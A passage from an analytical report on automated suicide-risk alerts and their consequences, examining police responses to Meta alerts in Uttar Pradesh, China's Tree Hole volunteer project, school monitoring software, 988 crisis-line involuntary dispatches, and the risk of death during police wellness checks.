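The centre's staff usually get a phone number linked to the account. They look up who registered the SIM card, find the phone's live location through a server belonging to the state's Special Task Force, and send the details to the district police and the emergency service. They aim to have an officer at the door within 15 minutes. In this case the local police traced the phone in five minutes, to a house two kilometres from the station. The man was lying on his bed, and his parents did not know anything was wrong.

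The officer in charge, Sanjeev Dubey, asked the man why he wanted to die. The man collected loan repayments for a microfinance company and felt responsible for money he could not recover. Dubey talked about life's ups and downs, told him about Indian cricketers who had struggled early in their careers, and gently warned him about legal consequences. He also asked the man's parents not to scold their son and to stay close to him. The man survived the night. Dubey had no official procedure to follow for any of this.

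In other cases officers arrived after an attempt had begun. In August 2025 police in Bareilly reached a 20-year-old student 16 minutes after an alert and found her ill, according to The Week's *UP cops foil college student's suicide bid in 16 mins* (2025). IANS's *Teen’s life saved in 12 minutes* reports that police in Raebareli reached an 18-year-old in 12 minutes and found him in critical condition. In June 2026 police in Meerut took eight minutes to reach a 25-year-old man, also in critical condition, who improved after hospital treatment. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported another eight-minute response, in Ghaziabad, in late November 2026.

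These cases are the best evidence for the scheme. The people had already harmed themselves, and officers got some of them to a hospital quickly. At least a few would probably have died otherwise. But the accounts come mostly from police statements, and police have little reason to publicise visits that went badly.

Finding someone can also violate their privacy. In October 2025 an officer reached a village in Unnao district 16 minutes after an alert about a 19-year-old, but the location was vague and the phone was in someone else's name. The officer showed the video to villagers until the village head helped to identify the house. The young man had prepared to kill himself, and he later told the officer that the police had given him "a second life". He may well have thought the rescue justified the exposure, but he would have to go on living among people who had seen the video.

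Police also searched for a student in Kanpur Dehat, going door to door with her photograph because her phone was off and they feared they were too late. When they found her, she said she had posted the video to get views. They counselled her for over an hour about the consequences, including police visits and scrutiny from neighbours. The police treated the case as a false alarm. They may have been right, but they had only her word for it, and the officer in Ohio had refused to accept a similar denial.

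The officers who make these visits almost never have formal mental health training. One told Srivastava that officers learn how to talk to people in distress by handling many cases. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta in India, thinks police can properly give what he calls psychological first aid, which means listening without judgement and connecting the person to further help. He distinguishes this from therapy and says it works only if there is somewhere to send people afterwards. India has fewer than one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people, so many of those flagged realistically had no one but a police officer to help them that night.

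Follow-up depends on the local station. In Rae Bareli, officers visited a 21-year-old woman, returned the next day and kept a quiet watch over the following days. Elsewhere, contact may end when the officers leave. "The police can rescue once," the head of the Social Media Centre told BOOM, and asked what would happen if the person tried again a month later. In January 2026, the police were still discussing a plan with UNICEF to provide counsellors by phone.

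### How Uttar Pradesh counts a life saved

The police have released a running total of lives saved since 1 January 2023. The table gives each total and the average monthly increase since the previous one. It treats the November 2025 total as running to the end of that month.

| Total up to | "Lives saved" | Added since the previous total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2024 | 457 | 457 | about 26 |
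| 25 August 2025 | 1,315 | 858 | about 60 |
| November 2025 | 1,597 | 282 | about 90 |
| 20 January 2026 | 1,915 | 318 | about 190 |
| 31 May 2026 | 3,011 | 1,096 | about 250 |

Judging by the first total, the police appear to count a life as saved whenever they make contact with the person after an alert. Greater Kashmir (2024), citing an official statement, reported that the police had received nearly 740 alerts by mid-June 2024 and saved 457 lives. In the other 280 or so cases, officers had not reached the person because the location was unclear, the phone was off or the case came from another state. The statement has no separate category for false alarms or for people who were distressed but would not have made an attempt.

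Unless a great many deaths went unrecorded, most of the 457 people whom officers reached would have survived that night without a visit. The 280 or so people whom police could not find provide a rough test of the claim, because officers often missed them for reasons, such as a vague address, that had little to do with how much danger they were in. If all 457 would have died without a visit, most of the 280 should have died too. The police have announced nothing like that many deaths, and the head of the centre told Srivastava that no case had ended in a death before officers arrived.

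The scheme may still be worthwhile. A study of Weibo comments by Fu and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 20 suicide attempts for every death. If all 3,011 people had been in the middle of an attempt, if 1 attempt in 21 would have been fatal, and if police prevented every one of those deaths, the scheme would have saved about 140 lives in under three and a half years. Some attempts are much more dangerous than average, which would raise the number, while false alarms and people who had not begun an attempt would lower it. Saving even a few dozen lives would be a considerable achievement for a system that relies mainly on emails and phone records.

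The increase in 2026 is harder to explain. NDTV (2026) reported a total of 1,915 in January, and The Tribune's *UP cops prevent suicide in 8 minutes after Meta alert* (2026) reported 3,011 by the end of May, an increase of more than half. Neither report gives a reason. Meta may have lowered its threshold or become better at recognising posts in Hindi. The police may have become better at finding people, or may have begun to count more kinds of contact. More people may also have been posting about suicide.

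The number of alerts would help distinguish these explanations. If alerts rose as fast as rescues, the change probably began with Meta or its users. If alerts stayed level, the police were reaching more people or counting differently. The police gave the number of alerts in 2024, but later reports give only the number of lives saved. At 250 a month, the reported total would be 3,000 lives saved a year, enough to visibly change the state's suicide statistics if each rescue prevented a death.

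Other Indian police forces count rescues in a similar way. Police in Mumbai reported saving nearly 180 people between January 2023 and mid-February 2024, according to IANS. Meta at first alerted them by email, and later added phone calls so that officers would respond sooner.

### China's Tree Hole project

Volunteers in China built an alarm system that doesn't depend on a platform's cooperation or begin with the police. After a young woman known online as Zou Fan died by suicide in 2012, other users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, began writing about their own despair in the comments under her account. More than 350,000 people have left over two million comments there. Chinese users call a place where people share their secrets a "tree hole", after a fairy tale.

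*A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's program, which reads the comments around the clock and rates each one from 0 to 10 based on how definite the plan seems and how soon the person might act. It compares the wording with a knowledge graph, a structured map of concepts about suicide, time, place and desire. At level 5, someone expresses a strong wish to die without mentioning a method. At level 6, they have a plan but no date, and at level 10, an attempt may be in progress. The program sends every comment at level 6 or above to a group chat of volunteers.

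The project had 389 volunteers, including more than 60 experts in psychiatry and psychology and 70 trained counsellors. Volunteers first send the person a private message. If they judge the risk to be level 8 or higher, they search the person's online traces for relatives or friends and alert them. They may also contact the police, including when someone who seems to be in great danger doesn't reply. The project's team checked 163 comments that the program had rated at level 6 or above and agreed with 82% of the ratings. Like the classifier results in the previous section, this figure measures agreement about what people wrote and doesn't show who was in danger.

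Between July 2018 and December 2020, volunteers reported contacting 11,716 people and preventing 3,629 "potential suicides". The second figure comes from a five-level scale on which volunteers rated their own work:

| Level | What the volunteer reported | People | Counted as prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent messages and got no reply | 5,283 | No |
| 2 | Got a reply, or joined a rescue group | 2,804 | No |
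| 3 | Exchanged several messages and eased the person's suicidal mood | 1,969 | Yes |
| 4 | Established personal contact, or alerted family, employers or police | 801 | Yes |
| 5 | Built trust and temporarily prevented a suicide, or helped to stop a group suicide | 859 | Yes |

More than half of the prevented suicides, 1,969 of 3,629, are therefore cases in which a volunteer believed that the person felt better after the conversation. Such conversations may be valuable, and may have been decisive for some people. But distress often eases within hours without any help, and the volunteer could see only what the person chose to write. The other 1,660 cases are stronger evidence, although level 4 includes some in which the volunteer only established contact.

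Some people may also be counted more than once, because each rescue team member filled in a personal workload form every quarter and several volunteers could work on the same case. The program identified 3,236 users at high risk from November 2018 to May 2020. The quarterly forms cover only two more months, from October 2018 to June 2020, but add up to 9,470 people. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Volunteers may have counted the same people several times, or found more people in other ways.

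The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to learn whether the users they identify later die by suicide, and they did not analyse deaths or attempts. They also write that suicides were "temporarily" prevented, a qualification that is easily lost when the figure is quoted alone. The 5,283 people who never replied also matter, because some may have been safe and annoyed by a stranger's message, while others may have died. Learning what happened to them would give the project some idea of how often its software finds people in danger whom a private message cannot reach.

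### School monitoring software

American schools have installed software that looks for the same kind of language in pupils' work. Gaggle scans the documents, emails and messages in pupils' school accounts, and the company's staff review what it flags before contacting the school. GoGuardian Beacon checks pupils' searches and writing on school-managed accounts and devices, and alerts staff the school has chosen. Schools have an advantage over Facebook because the person who gets the alert may know the child and can talk to them the next morning. That advantage mostly disappears at night, when a counsellor who reads an alert at home may be unable to reach the parents and may see no option except calling the police.

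In a 2023 study published by the research institute RAND, Lynsay Ayer and colleagues interviewed school staff, parents and others about how schools used the software and what effects they thought it had. Some staff said it had helped them find pupils at imminent risk whom they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also heard concerns about privacy and about schools with too few counsellors to respond, and they found little evidence on how accurate the software was or whether it benefited pupils. Interviews are a good way to learn how a program works in practice, but staff will remember a rescue more easily than a pupil who stopped writing honestly because of the monitoring, and the study had no comparison group.

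In December 2024 Ellen Barry reported in the New York Times on two night-time police visits prompted by monitoring software. In Fairfield County, Connecticut, police woke a family because the software had flagged a poem their 17-year-old daughter had written years before. Her mother called it one of the worst experiences of the girl's life. In Neosho, Missouri, a small district that uses GoGuardian Beacon, a girl messaged a friend on her school laptop that she intended to harm herself. The alert went to the school's head counsellor, who contacted the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother. The girl had already made an attempt and was taken to hospital. Her mother had not known that anything was wrong, which makes this a stronger case for the software than most published rescues.

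If both places had barred sending police at night, the Connecticut family would have been spared, but the girl in Neosho might have died. Requiring someone to check the date of a document first would also have spared the family, at almost no risk to the girl. Checks like this may prevent some of the harm from false alarms without raising the threshold for everyone.

In August 2025, the Associated Press used public records to examine larger numbers of alerts. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary examinations under the Baker Act, the state law that allows authorities to hold someone for a psychiatric assessment. That is about one examination for every seven alerts. Gaggle also flags threats and other problems, so the proportion among suicide alerts may have been higher. Some of the 72 children may have been in serious danger and may have got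 treatment because of the examination. The total doesn't show how many needed to be held, or how the children were doing a month later.

In Lawrence, Kansas, the news agency found that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds were not a problem, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. The alerts covered more than suicide, and officials could have been wrong to judge some of them harmless.

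### What it would take to count a life saved

The programmes' figures can't be added together or compared because each programme counts something different. Facebook counted wellness checks, people reached and reports. Uttar Pradesh counts people officers found, and Tree Hole counts conversations its volunteers thought went well. A large total may mean only that a programme has a low threshold or a generous definition.

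The counts do show two things that a developer planning a similar system would need to know. The first is that an alert can bring responders to a person's home within minutes, even when family in the next room has noticed nothing. The second is how much work a programme creates for others, such as the police stations in Uttar Pradesh that now take on 250 cases a month.

To turn a count into an estimate of lives saved, a programme would have to record what responders found (an attempt in progress, preparations, distress without a plan, or a mistake) and whether someone else had already called for help. In Rock Hill the police had two other callers and still needed Facebook, whereas in Macon they had found the teenager without it. Recording these facts requires no new technology. Facebook's reviewers could have asked the dispatcher in the same phone call, and police officers could add them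 to the reports they already have to write.

Later outcomes are harder to measure because someone has to follow up. Indian police could check after a month on the people they reached and those they could not find, if the people agreed or a health agency did it confidentially. Schools are better placed than the police or Meta because they see most of their pupils every day. Districts also adopt the software at different times, so researchers could compare suicide attempts, hospital visits and requests for counselling before and after each district began using it. Suicide deaths are too rare to study this way in a single district, but several hundred districts together might be enough. Such a study could also include pupils the software never flagged. Some of them will have attempted suicide, and others may have learned to keep their thoughts off a school laptop.

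## How often do crisis lines send help without consent, and what follows?

A crisis line counsellor can ask the person what is happening, whereas Facebook's reviewers and the police in Uttar Pradesh had only a post to go on when they received an alert. Crisis lines also have written rules for overriding a caller's wishes, and some have published how often they do so.

Most of the American figures come from the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs with federal money. Until July 2022 it was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline and had a longer phone number. Platforms and chatbots often show its number to American users who seem suicidal.

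### How a counsellor judges imminent risk

If Dana had called 988 instead of posting, she would have reached a service that advises its counsellors to ask about suicide within roughly five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a chat. If she said she had thought about suicide in the past few days, the counsellor would have to assess her desire to die, intent, capability and buffers. Desire includes hopelessness, psychological pain and feeling like a burden. Intent covers a plan, preparations or a statement that she means to die. Capability covers anything that makes her more able to act, such as an earlier attempt or being drunk. Buffers are protections, such as a friend nearby or plans for the future.

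Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, explain how suicidal desire, intent, capability and buffers combine. Desire is common and does not amount to imminent risk by itself. If the caller also has either intent or capability, buffers may determine whether the risk is imminent. If all three are present, buffers may make no difference. Dana's "You'd all be better off without me" suggests desire, but it doesn't show whether she has a plan or whether a housemate is awake, which a counsellor could find out in a minute or two.

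Good questions don't guarantee a correct prediction. In 2016 Gould and colleagues knew of no test of how much these factors contribute to imminent risk. Drapeau reported in a 2024 white paper for Vibrant, *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, that nobody had yet studied whether the factors predict suicide in the short term. Drapeau also cites the psychiatrist Robert I. Simon, who argued that suicide risk can change from minute to minute, making any prediction of imminent suicide "illusory".

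### What the policy requires before a dispatch

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors who find imminent risk to first seek the caller's cooperation in staying safe, for example by agreeing on a safety plan, asking a friend to stay the night or getting a lift to a hospital. Centres must know the local alternatives to 911, such as mobile crisis teams, and teach their counsellors how to reach them. Involuntary dispatch is for cases in which attempts to gain the caller's cooperation fail or a suicide attempt is already in progress.

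The guide defines an attempt in progress as something a person has already done in order to die, or something that could be lethal whatever they intended. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a person has made preparations and is very close to acting but there is still time to talk. The counsellor must then try to reduce the danger before calling anyone.

A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open, but the policy treats their approval before a dispatch as ideal rather than required. Depending on the centre's own rules, one counsellor may be able to send police to a caller's home without approval. A supervisor must review the decision afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, and consider whether something less invasive would have worked. Waiting for approval could be fatal if an attempt has begun. When nobody has started an attempt, taking a few minutes to consult a supervisor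 would probably carry much less risk, and could prevent a mistake that a later review cannot undo.

### The calls that led to the rule

The rule began as a response to counsellors who did too little. Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*, listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. According to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Background Paper NSPL Risk Assessment Standards* (2016), counsellors never asked 723 of 1,431 callers about suicidal thoughts. It also reports that counsellors knew on 159 calls that the caller was considering suicide and had decided how, but they asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was under way.

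A suicide attempt was in progress on 33 calls. The listeners knew that emergency services were sent in six of those cases, and in another eight the caller changed their mind. The listeners observed nothing that reduced the danger in the remaining 19, so more than half of the callers may have hung up in as much danger as before. Some counsellors may have called for help without the listeners knowing, but Drapeau reports that counsellors did not try to start a rescue in ten cases.

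In January 2008, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's steering committee approved a policy that introduced a network-wide duty to send help without consent, termed "active rescue". Centres had to follow it from early 2012. *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) sets out the reasoning. Vibrant replaced the policy in 2022 and dropped the phrase. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new version was "not that different" in practice. She is right about when counsellors must override a refusal, but the current policy does more to make centres look for alternatives to the police.

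Counsellors seem to have become more willing to act. Gould and colleagues asked 132 counsellors at eight centres to fill in a form after every call in 2012 that they judged to involve imminent risk. They reported 491 calls, 99 of which involved an attempt in progress. Emergency services went out on 76 of those 99 calls (77%), compared with 18% in the earlier study.

Part of that difference probably comes from how the two studies found their cases. Mishara's team could hear an attempt that the counsellor missed. In the later study, a counsellor who missed the danger would not have filled in a form, so the worst failures would not appear in the results.

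### Where the "1%" comes from

CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reported that around 1% of callers get an involuntary rescue. Drapeau's white paper, the source of that figure, also gives 2.0% and 24.8%. The three figures are compatible because they measure different things.

Centres that reported data between October 2019 and September 2023 answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services in response to 38,759 of them (2.0%). Of these dispatches, 16,779 were voluntary, 16,402 were involuntary, and 5,578 were cases in which responders could not find the person. Involuntary dispatches made up 0.8% of all calls, a figure CBS News rounded up. They were equal to 24.8% of the number of calls that counsellors judged to involve imminent risk (66,209).

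The 24.8% figure is uncertain because centres reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some of the 16,402 dispatches may not have come from the 66,209 imminent-risk calls. The 5,578 cases may also overlap with the other two categories, and they include one centre's entry of 1,886 for a single month, which is probably a mistake. Even if all 5,578 were additional involuntary dispatches, the share of all calls that led to one would rise only to 1.1%.

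Suicidal callers have a higher chance of an involuntary dispatch than the 0.8% for all callers, because many people call about something else. Gould and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of callers are suicidal. If nearly all involuntary dispatches involve these callers, their chance is roughly 3%, or 1 in 30.

Centres reported their data voluntarily. Vibrant paid them extra for it until September 2021, and many stopped sending it after that. The table shows sums of Drapeau's quarterly figures.

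| Year to September | Centres reporting, first to last quarter | Calls answered | Involuntary dispatches | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 92 to 88 | 647,077 | 5,752 | 0.89% |
| 2021 | 85 to 84 | 739,809 | 6,909 | 0.93% |
| 2022 | 56 to 34 | 329,980 | 2,372 | 0.72% |
| 2023 | 25 to 20 | 251,451 | 1,369 | 0.54% |

Counsellors may have become more reluctant to send help without consent, or the centres that kept reporting may always have done it less often. More than four-fifths of the calls came before the 988 number existed. A separate dataset from 163 centres, covering April to September 2021, showed a similar rate of 0.7%, so a few unusual centres are less likely to explain the result.

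A national average can also hide large differences between centres. In 2007, four Lifeline centres supplied data on 42,242 calls. One had sent emergency services, with or without consent, on 0.5% of its calls, and another on 8.5%. Differences among callers may explain some of that gap, but the Lifeline concluded that centres differed substantially in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it. Callers cannot know which kind of centre will answer.

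Newer state data show a similar spread. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025) reports 2024 figures from 30 states, covering 988 and other crisis lines. In the median state, 1.0% of contacts led staff to contact or send the police, with a range of 0% to 6% across states. Those figures include people who consented, while Drapeau's involuntary dispatches could include ambulances and mobile crisis teams, so neither source shows how often police go to someone who has refused.

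According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), 988 now gets more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month. Even at the low rates in the table, that would mean roughly 40,000 to 70,000 involuntary dispatches a year, if texts and chats lead to them as often as calls do.

Crisis Text Line, a separate service, is closer to an automated system because software moves the messages it rates most urgent up the queue. A counsellor then asks about suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means and whether the person expects to act within 24 to 48 hours. If they cannot agree on a safety plan, a clinical supervisor decides whether to contact 911. The service says this happens in 0.82% of conversations, or about 28 times a day, which implies about 3,400 conversations daily. But it also says that rescues follow "40% of that 1%" of conversations, which would imply about 7,000 conversations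 daily if there are 28 rescues a day. The two rates can't both be right, and neither separates texters who consented from those who didn't.

### Who gets an involuntary dispatch

Gould and colleagues' study gives the most detail about individual decisions. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of the 491 imminent-risk calls and without it on 24.6%. On 39.1%, they thought the danger had fallen enough during the call that emergency services weren't needed. A platform might have reported these callers to the police based on their first message.

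Counsellors acted without the caller's agreement on 136 calls, in most cases by sending emergency services. An attempt was in progress on 51 of these calls and not on 76, and on the other nine the counsellor did not know. The case for acting is much stronger when an attempt is in progress, because someone who is already injured may die without treatment. Otherwise, it depends on a prediction that nobody has properly tested.

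Involuntary interventions were also more common when the caller engaged little with the counsellor. They happened on 54% of those calls, compared with 18% of calls in which the caller engaged well. In the least engaged group, which the researchers also considered the most dangerous, counsellors could not say whether the person felt helpless in 91% of calls. They therefore often had to decide on the most intrusive response with the least information about the caller. A caller may go quiet because they are close to death, or because they have just realised that the police might come.

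Volunteers acted without the caller's agreement on 43% of their imminent-risk calls and paid staff on 24%. SAMHSA's *Networking Suicide Prevention Hotlines* (2018), an evaluation plan from the federal agency that funds the line, suggests that the rates differed mainly because volunteers had less practice, as they spent fewer hours a week answering calls. Volunteers may also have received more difficult calls. If practice is the reason, giving counsellors more practice might prevent some involuntary dispatches without leaving anyone in more danger.

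A platform that reports a user is in much the same position as someone who calls 988 about a friend. Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 172 such calls about people at imminent risk in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*. Drapeau reports that either the counsellor or the caller contacted emergency services in 58% of them. In the 2021 data from 163 centres, voluntary and involuntary dispatches were about equally common overall, but third-party calls led to 1,316 involuntary dispatches and 744 voluntary ones. One likely reason is that nobody had been able to ask the person at risk for consent. A company that sends alerts without first speaking to its users should expect a high proportion of the resulting dispatches to be involuntary.

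Goldman, Elser and colleagues (2025) examined who gets transferred to 911, using 3,538 calls to Georgia's state crisis line from 2016 to 2018. Danger to the caller was the reason for 58% of the transfers. Of the people transferred, 53% were Black, compared with about a third of Georgia's population. Counsellors may have been quicker to call 911 for Black callers, or Black people may have used the line more. Telling which would require the racial breakdown of all callers. The reasons for transfer also differed by race.

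### After the dispatch

Responders don't always reach the caller. The 2010 policy paper reports that at one New York centre, responders did not see or transport nearly a third of the people for whom the centre had started a rescue. In Drapeau's data, responders failed to find roughly one person in ten, excluding the suspicious entry of 1,886. The current policy requires centres to confirm that responders made contact, for example by staying on the line or checking with the 911 centre, and to keep trying if they didn't.

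There is little information about injuries and hospital stays. The form on which centres reported their dispatches to Vibrant had no field for whether the person went to hospital, was hurt or died. In SAMHSA's evaluation, counsellors noted a hospital stay only if the centre heard of it, and the researchers collected nothing directly from callers. In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024), the 988 Lifeline says counsellors must learn that police encounters can end in injury or death, that a forced visit can cause trauma and shame, and that the bills can add to the troubles behind a crisis. It also argues that extreme distress can stop people from seeing any way out except suicide.

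Survival is the most important outcome, but neither Drapeau's figures nor the 2016 Gould study shows how many people were alive a month or a year after an involuntary dispatch. The Georgia study describes who was transferred and why, but not whether they survived. Some of the 51 people who were attempting suicide when counsellors overrode their wishes probably survived because help was sent. For the 76 who were not attempting suicide, it is much harder to say whether the visits prevented deaths, caused them or made no difference.

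Following up with callers is difficult but possible. Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and reached 380 of them again within three weeks. Suicidal feelings fell during the call and continued to fall afterwards. Counsellors contacted emergency services for 136 of the 1,085, but the follow-up results are averaged over everyone who responded, so they don't show how people in that group were doing.

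A Chinese hotline reached far more of its callers. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* started with 2,000 young people at high risk, and the researchers contacted 1,656 of them at least once over the following year. Of those, 278 (17%) had carried out a suicidal act. The people they couldn't reach were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent in the first call, so the true proportion may be higher. An American centre could use the same approach to compare callers who were sent help without their consent with similar callers who weren't, though this study didn't examine involuntary dispatch.

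Most official measures do not measure this. GAO, the watchdog agency of the US Congress, reports that SAMHSA judges the line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and how long people wait. NRI found that only eight states measured whether their crisis services reduced suicide attempts or deaths.

It is also uncertain whether people call again after a dispatch. The 3,538 transfers in Georgia involved 3,132 different people, so 406 were repeats. At least some callers therefore contacted the line again after it transferred them to 911, though a few may have been calling back about the same crisis. The data can't show how many others decided never to call again. The possibility that people stop calling is one reason Trans Lifeline, in *The Problem With 988* (2024), wants crisis lines to stop intervening without consent.

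### Suicides among young people since 988 began

The best evidence that 988 saves lives is an April 2026 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. After 988 launched, 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, compared with the 39,901 the researchers had expected without it. That is 4,372 fewer deaths, or about 11%. The reductions were larger in places where use of the line had grown most.

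The expected number estimates what would have happened without 988, and it would be too high if suicides among young people were about to fall anyway. Comparing places helps with this problem, because a change that affected the whole country equally would have lowered deaths just as much where few people used 988. The letter therefore improves on the earlier evidence. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* had noted that no study had yet shown that crisis lines reduce a community's suicide rate.

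Growth in other crisis services could also account for some of the fall. KFF reports that states were expanding these services over the same period. Mobile crisis teams handled 40% more cases than in 2022, and the number of people using crisis stabilization centres, which offer short stays outside hospital, more than doubled. A state that promoted 988 heavily may also have invested more in these services.

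Even if 988 caused the whole reduction, we could not tell from the letter how much involuntary dispatch contributed. The network had required the practice since 2012, before 988 launched. The launch brought in more callers, which increased conversations, referrals and dispatches in the same places at the same time. Conversations alone might explain the reduction. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls.

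The total number of suicides would also be consistent with involuntary dispatches either saving thousands of lives or reducing the number that 988 saves. By March 2026, 988 had received 23.3 million contacts since its launch. If 0.8% of those led to an involuntary dispatch, there were about 190,000 such dispatches, among people of all ages. If one in 50 prevented a death, they saved about 3,800 lives. But 988 might have saved more lives without them if they prevented no deaths and the fear of them kept some people from calling.

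Differences between counsellors might help separate these effects. Which counsellor a caller reaches is partly a matter of chance, and some counsellors send help without consent much more often than others. Researchers could compare later deaths and hospital stays among people who reached a counsellor who often does this with those among people who reached one who rarely does. They would need a very large number of calls and a confidential way to link phone numbers to health and death records. They would also have to allow for other differences between counsellors, since those who seldom call the police may be better at talking to people.

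## How dangerous is a police wellness check, and do other responders do better?

Most police visits to people in distress end without anyone getting hurt, but in a few, officers kill the person they came to help. The Washington Post's *When calls for help result in police shootings* (2022) reports at least 178 such deaths in the United States from 2019 to 2021, about 59 a year. Reporters searched the newspaper's database of fatal police shootings for cases in which the caller was mainly worried about the person and nobody had reported an imminent danger to others. Many callers reported a suicide threat or a mental health crisis, or asked for a wellness check. The count excludes people who survived a shooting or died from other kinds of force.

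### Damian Daniels

Damian Daniels, a 30-year-old Black combat veteran, lived alone in San Antonio, Texas. In August 2020, after the deaths of his sister, father and uncle, he began sending paranoid text messages to his brother Brendan, who was 800 miles away in Colorado. Brendan was wary of calling the police, so he called the Red Cross, which then contacted 911.

Sheriff's deputies visited Daniels three times in 48 hours, and the first two visits passed without incident. On the third, he stood in his doorway wearing a holstered gun that he legally owned. KSAT's *Bexar County Sheriff's Office releases names of deputies involved in Damian Daniels' case* (2020) reports that deputies talked with him for 30 minutes before a two-minute struggle. The Post reports that the encounter escalated when deputies lunged at him. They used Tasers, and then one deputy shot him twice in the chest. A grand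 jury did not indict the deputy, according to Black America Web's *Deputy Not Indicted On Murder Of Black Veteran Having A Mental Episode* (2021).

The sheriff gave a different account of how the visits began. In San Antonio Report's *Judge Wolff, advocates lament Damian Daniels death at hands of sheriffs deputies*, he said the family had called his office about suicidal thoughts, and that Daniels had also called for help but declined to go to hospital.

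The sheriff's office had a 16-member mental health team, but no one from it went on the third visit. Nelson Wolff, the county's top elected official, told the local television station KENS 5 that a team member should have gone. He speculated that information was lost between dispatchers and patrol deputies because the Red Cross had made the call. If he was right, Brendan's attempt to protect his brother made a specialist less likely to come. An alert from a technology company also reaches the police through an intermediary.

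### What "74% more likely" compares

Ward, Cepeda and colleagues (2024), in *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police*, used news reports and public records to study everyone American police shot and injured from 2015 to 2020. They found 1,769 people a year, 55% of whom died. Their finding that shootings during well-being checks were 74% more likely to be fatal is the most widely quoted statistic about wellness checks. It is easy to misread because the study included only people who were shot, so it doesn't measure how often a check leads to a shooting.

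The 74% figure compares how likely people were to die of their wounds when police shot them during a well-being check and when police shot them after a report of gunfire. The study includes only encounters in which police shot someone and leaves out the many checks that ended peacefully, so it doesn't show that a check is 74% more dangerous than another kind of police visit.

The 74% is also an increase in odds, which is larger than the increase in probability. Of the 155 well-being checks in which police shot someone, 101 (65%) ended in a death, compared with 525 of 963 (55%) for reports of gunfire. In these raw figures, a shooting at a well-being check was about a fifth more likely to be fatal. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the person's age and weapon, the increase in odds fell from 74% to 32%. The margin of error ran from 15% lower odds to 105% higher, so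 there may be no real difference.

The study also found that people shot by police after a 911 dispatch had 46% higher odds of dying than those shot in encounters that officers began themselves, and most of this difference remained after adjustment. The researchers suggest that callers and dispatchers may pass on their own alarm, so that officers arrive expecting a threat. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, and dispatched calls may differ in ways that news reports don't record. Still, the possibility gives a company that sends alerts a reason to tell dispatchers plainly what it knows, including, if true, that nobody has mentioned a weapon or threatened anyone else.

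*Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2,454 people in the same data whose cases involved mental illness, suicidal behaviour or substance use. Two-thirds of them died. News accounts described 81% as violent or threatening towards others, though such accounts often rely on the police version of events. Another 10% (245 people, or about 41 a year) reportedly showed only suicidal or self-harming behaviour.

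### A rough risk per visit

Estimating the risk of a visit requires knowing the number of visits. There seems to be no national count, but some cities publish their own. Zárate (2024), in *911 Event Data Analysis Report*, found that police in San José, California, handle nearly 20,000 welfare checks a year. In 2022, officers could not find the person in 15% of checks, and under 1% ended in an arrest or citation. San José has about a million residents, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 6.6 million checks a year.

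A second method gives a similar estimate. Americans make 240 million 911 calls a year, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Most 911 Calls Have Nothing To Do With Crime*, and Arnold Ventures' *Dialing the Black Box* reports that call-takers resolve about half without involving a dispatcher. Welfare checks made up 4.9% of San José's police events in the first nine months of 2023. Applying that share to the other 120 million calls gives 5.9 million checks a year. Both estimates rely on data from San José, which may be unusual.

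Dispatchers record fewer calls as mental health calls. The Vera Institute of Justice's *911 Analysis* (2022) found that these averaged 2.1% of calls in nine cities, which would be about 2.5 million a year nationally. *A trans-disciplinary approach to assessing police responses to mental heath crisis* cites other estimates, which range from 1% to 30% of police contacts across North America and Europe.

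The table combines these figures with the deaths that the Post and Ward, Cepeda and colleagues counted.

| Fatal police shootings a year | Visits a year | Risk of death per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 17, at calls recorded as well-being checks | 6.6 million welfare checks | about 1 in 390,000 |
| 65, at calls recorded as suicidal or behavioural health crises | 2.5 million mental health calls | about 1 in 39,000 |
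| 59, after calls for help | 0.8 million welfare checks with a mental health flag | about 1 in 13,000 |

The lowest estimate is probably too low for someone like Dana, because many welfare checks are for people who have simply not answered the phone. The highest uses San José's finding that 12% of its checks in 2023 involved a mental health condition. It is probably too high, because many of the 59 deaths followed calls that dispatchers would have recorded as something other than a welfare check. All three estimates leave out deaths from restraint or other force. For a visit to a person who may be suicidal, a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 seems a reasonable guess, but the true risk could be several times higher or lower.

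If a company's alerts led to 100,000 American police visits a year, the estimates in the table imply between one shooting death every four years and about eight a year.

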